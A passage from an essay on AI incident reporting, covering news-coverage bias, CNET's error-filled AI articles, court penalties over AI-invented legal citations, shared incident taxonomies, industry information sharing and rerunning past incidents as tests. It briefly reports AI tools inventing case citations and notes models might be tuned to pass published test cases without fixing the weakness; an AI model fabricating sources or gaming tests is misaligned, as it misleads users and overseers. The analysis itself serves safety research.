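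The percentages are better evidence about public responses than about repairs. News outlets cover lawsuits but usually not changes to a reward signal, so the study probably understates technical corrections. Denial is probably also more common than the table shows, since a company's silence rarely prompts an article. The same incident may appear in more than one collection, and some responses were only promises.

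Popchanovska and colleagues did not measure whether the responses worked, and some of their cases show why checking matters. The news site CNET found errors in articles written by AI, corrected more than half of the articles and paused the project. A month after telling staff it would stop using the AI tool, CNET was reportedly preparing to use it again. In three lawsuits, courts penalised lawyers who cited cases invented by AI, but the articles about these lawsuits mentioned no restriction on the AI tools. The penalties may make lawyers more careful, but other users could still receive invented cases.

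### Learning across incidents

Other companies can learn from an incident only if they can recognise the same factor in their own systems. Shared codes for these factors would help. A code for "a tool returned missing or outdated information without a warning" would connect the pharmacy's empty lookup with the power-tool shop's old returns page, although one incident involved medicines and the other a battery. Sidhu and colleagues note that finding patterns across incidents requires a common taxonomy. If the records also included codes for each repair and what happened afterwards, researchers could begin to compare repairs.

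Near misses provide more data than serious accidents, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary sharing usually suits near misses better than mandatory reporting. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

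The forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no figures. The agreement is too narrow to cover many of the failures described here. The pharmacy chain is not a member, and an empty leaflet lookup may not fit any of the three categories. Deployers in the same industry could share such cases through a trade body that removes names and customer details.

Companies also need to publish corrections when an earlier explanation turns out to be wrong. A developer that read only Anthropic's July account of its security tests might have checked only its own network settings. Anthropic's August update gave that developer a reason to also test its models for biased reasoning and recklessness. A company that corrects its account should notify the databases and authorities that hold the old one, since many readers will never see a new blog post.

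It is hard to show that reporting systems reduce recurrence, even in other industries. Aviation has become much safer since its confidential reporting system began in 1976, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved. The number of reports is a poor measure of success because it rises when people become more willing to report. Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting information does not by itself reduce risk, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond.

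AI researchers can measure recurrence more directly, because they can rerun past incidents on new systems. Wang and colleagues' offline replications could serve as a shared test for each new generation of models. Developers might train their models to pass the published cases, so the researchers would need to keep some cases secret. If the failure rate fell on the published cases but not on the secret ones, developers would have fixed the examples without correcting the underlying weakness.
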